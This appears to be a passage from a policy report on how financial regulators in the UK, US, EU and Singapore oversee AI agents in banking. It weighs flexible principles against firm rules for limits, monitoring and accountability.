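Reported adoption was lower in a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in which 52% of financial-sector respondents said they were actively using agents (Reuters, 2026). More than half of those were running pilots.

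Keeping people in charge of decisions slows an agent down but does not prevent aggregate harm. If 50 loan officers all follow advice from an agent that is too cautious about applicants with short credit histories, the bank will refuse too many of them, even though a person made every decision.

The survey suggests firms are less well prepared to notice this kind of problem. Controls on data before deployment were more common than monitoring afterwards. Suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated highly material, and for such systems 81% of respondents relied on the supplier's assurances and contract terms. A supplier can vouch for its own model but usually can't see how the model's output combines with the bank's other systems.

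### Near misses and customer outcomes

On 19 October, the FCA published observations on good and poor practice, which drew on tests with firms. Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, highlighted three themes: customer outcomes, accountable governance and planning for failure.

The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. This focus on outcomes suits aggregate harm better than a transaction threshold does, because a bank whose three agents each followed their lending limits would still have to answer for unaffordable debt caused by their combined lending. In its consumer law guidance for all industries, the Competition and Markets Authority also tells businesses to act promptly on problems with AI agents, particularly when many people may be affected.

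According to Legal 500, firms will also have to tell the FCA about significant AI failures and near misses, under the rules that already cover major incidents. These reports could help the FCA notice harm that no single firm can see. Suppose a supplier updates its model, and refund agents at three banks approach their daily limits on total refunds. None of the banks loses much, but three reports in one week would point the FCA to the common cause. Banks need to have set these limits for this to work, because a bank that doesn't add up its refunds will not know that it came close to a large loss.

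Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee on 13 October that the priority was to make full use of the regulator's existing powers over AI. The FCA is not asking for new ones, but it plans to work with other regulators, industry and AI companies on a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, also did not call for new regulation in a speech on AI agents in November. He argued that delegating decisions to someone whose aims may differ from one's own is an old problem.

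### Credit scoring in the EU and guidance in Singapore

The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, classes AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues list risk management, human oversight and quality management among the main duties for such systems. A bank that only uses a scoring system has fewer duties than the provider, which must also monitor the system after launch. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and those for credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027.

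Most of these duties apply to each system separately, so a bank could meet them for three lending agents without adding up what one customer owes across all three. Article 72 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, goes further by requiring providers to analyse, as part of monitoring after launch, how a system interacts with other AI systems where this is relevant. The credit-scoring category also excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so it would not cover a fraud model like the one in Aldridge and Krawciw's example, which wrongly declined far more payments from one group of customers.

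Singapore relies on guidance. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. Under the first, automated decisions should not systematically disadvantage individuals or groups without justification. A bank can test this only by comparing many decisions. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has a separate framework for AI agents. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues say it favours monitoring agents as they run, limiting their autonomy, tracing who is accountable and preserving people's ability to oversee them.

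### The texts compared

In the table, the FSB column describes the June draft. The OCC column follows the law firms' summaries, the UK column mainly follows Legal 500, and the Singapore column mainly follows de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues. A dash means there is no detail on the point in those accounts or in the EU articles discussed above.

| | FSB | OCC | UK | EU (credit scoring) | Singapore |
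|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding force | None | No new duties, but examiners may refer to it | Existing rules bind firms, and the new observations are examples | Law, with duties from December 2027 | Guidance |
| Approval threshold | "Above a certain value", with no figure | No fixed amount | — | — | — |
| Irreversibility | A risk, since some actions may be impossible to put right | Affects how much human review is suitable | — | — | — |
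| Tiers | Controls in proportion to risk | Four illustrative tiers | Risk-based controls | One high-risk class | Limits on autonomy |
| Aggregate monitoring | Tests of how agents interact | Rate limits, circuit breakers and shared suppliers | Customer outcomes and near-miss reports | Providers monitor systems after launch | Fairness to groups, and monitoring of running agents |
| Named owner | Staff responsible at each stage | An owner for each use | Senior managers | People assigned to oversee each system | Traceable accountability |

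The UK's Senior Managers Regime gives the clearest answer on ownership, though not for totals that several managers produced together.

### The case for flexible principles

Banks argue that agents differ too much for one set of controls. An agent that drafts internal notes does not need the same approval points as one that sends payments, and JPMorgan Chase wants each firm to set controls based on its own risk assessment. It also points out that a bank using another company's agent may depend on that company for the information needed to oversee the agent. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), a trade body, asked the FSB to keep its practices principles-based and proportionate to the risk, and not to turn them into prescriptive requirements.

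Supervisors could also write the wrong rule. If a supervisor had turned the FSB's draft into a legal requirement for human approval above €10,000, banks would have spent money on approvals while the €60 refunds continued. Researchers have not yet published a trial that compares these controls in a real bank, so supervisors would have little evidence for choosing between them. The OCC calls its framework a "living document" and can revise it more easily than a regulation.

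Broad duties can also cover harm that nobody foresaw. A rule requiring good outcomes for customers applies whether one careless decision or thousands of reasonable ones caused the harm. But a bank may find out what the duty required only after customers have lost money.

### The case for firm rules

An opinion article in American Banker supports the OCC's decision to stop applying the 2011 model-risk guidance to AI systems it did not fit, but argues that removing the guidance without a replacement is dangerous. The article also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that the guidance was legally a rule despite its label. Banks may therefore feel bound by official guidance without being sure what it requires. The OCC's November framework gives them a better idea of what examiners will ask but sets no standard for them to meet.

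Some harms may justify a fixed rule even when the details of good practice are uncertain. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that detecting a problem or planning to reverse it cannot be enough when the harm is irreversible and large enough to exceed the firm's risk appetite. In such cases, the agent should not have permission to take the action, or the action should go through a separate process that has its own authorisation and is not run by an agent. The paper derives this from its own mathematical model and presents it as a design principle, but a supervisor could adopt it as a narrow requirement.

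Competition is another reason for rules. If all funds must limit their borrowing in the same way, a cautious fund no longer falls behind its rivals in calm years. Voluntary practice can be uneven even within one firm. At Citigroup, the New York desk had a hard block on the value of a whole basket nine years before the London desk did.

Rule 15c3-5 was already in force when Knight lost more than $460 million, which shows that a binding rule works only if firms follow it. The rule requires each broker to limit its total exposure but leaves the amount to the broker's judgment. Supervisors could similarly require banks to set a total limit for payment agents. They would also need to review the amounts, since a bank could choose a limit as high as Citigroup's $4 billion for a desk that meant to sell $58 million.
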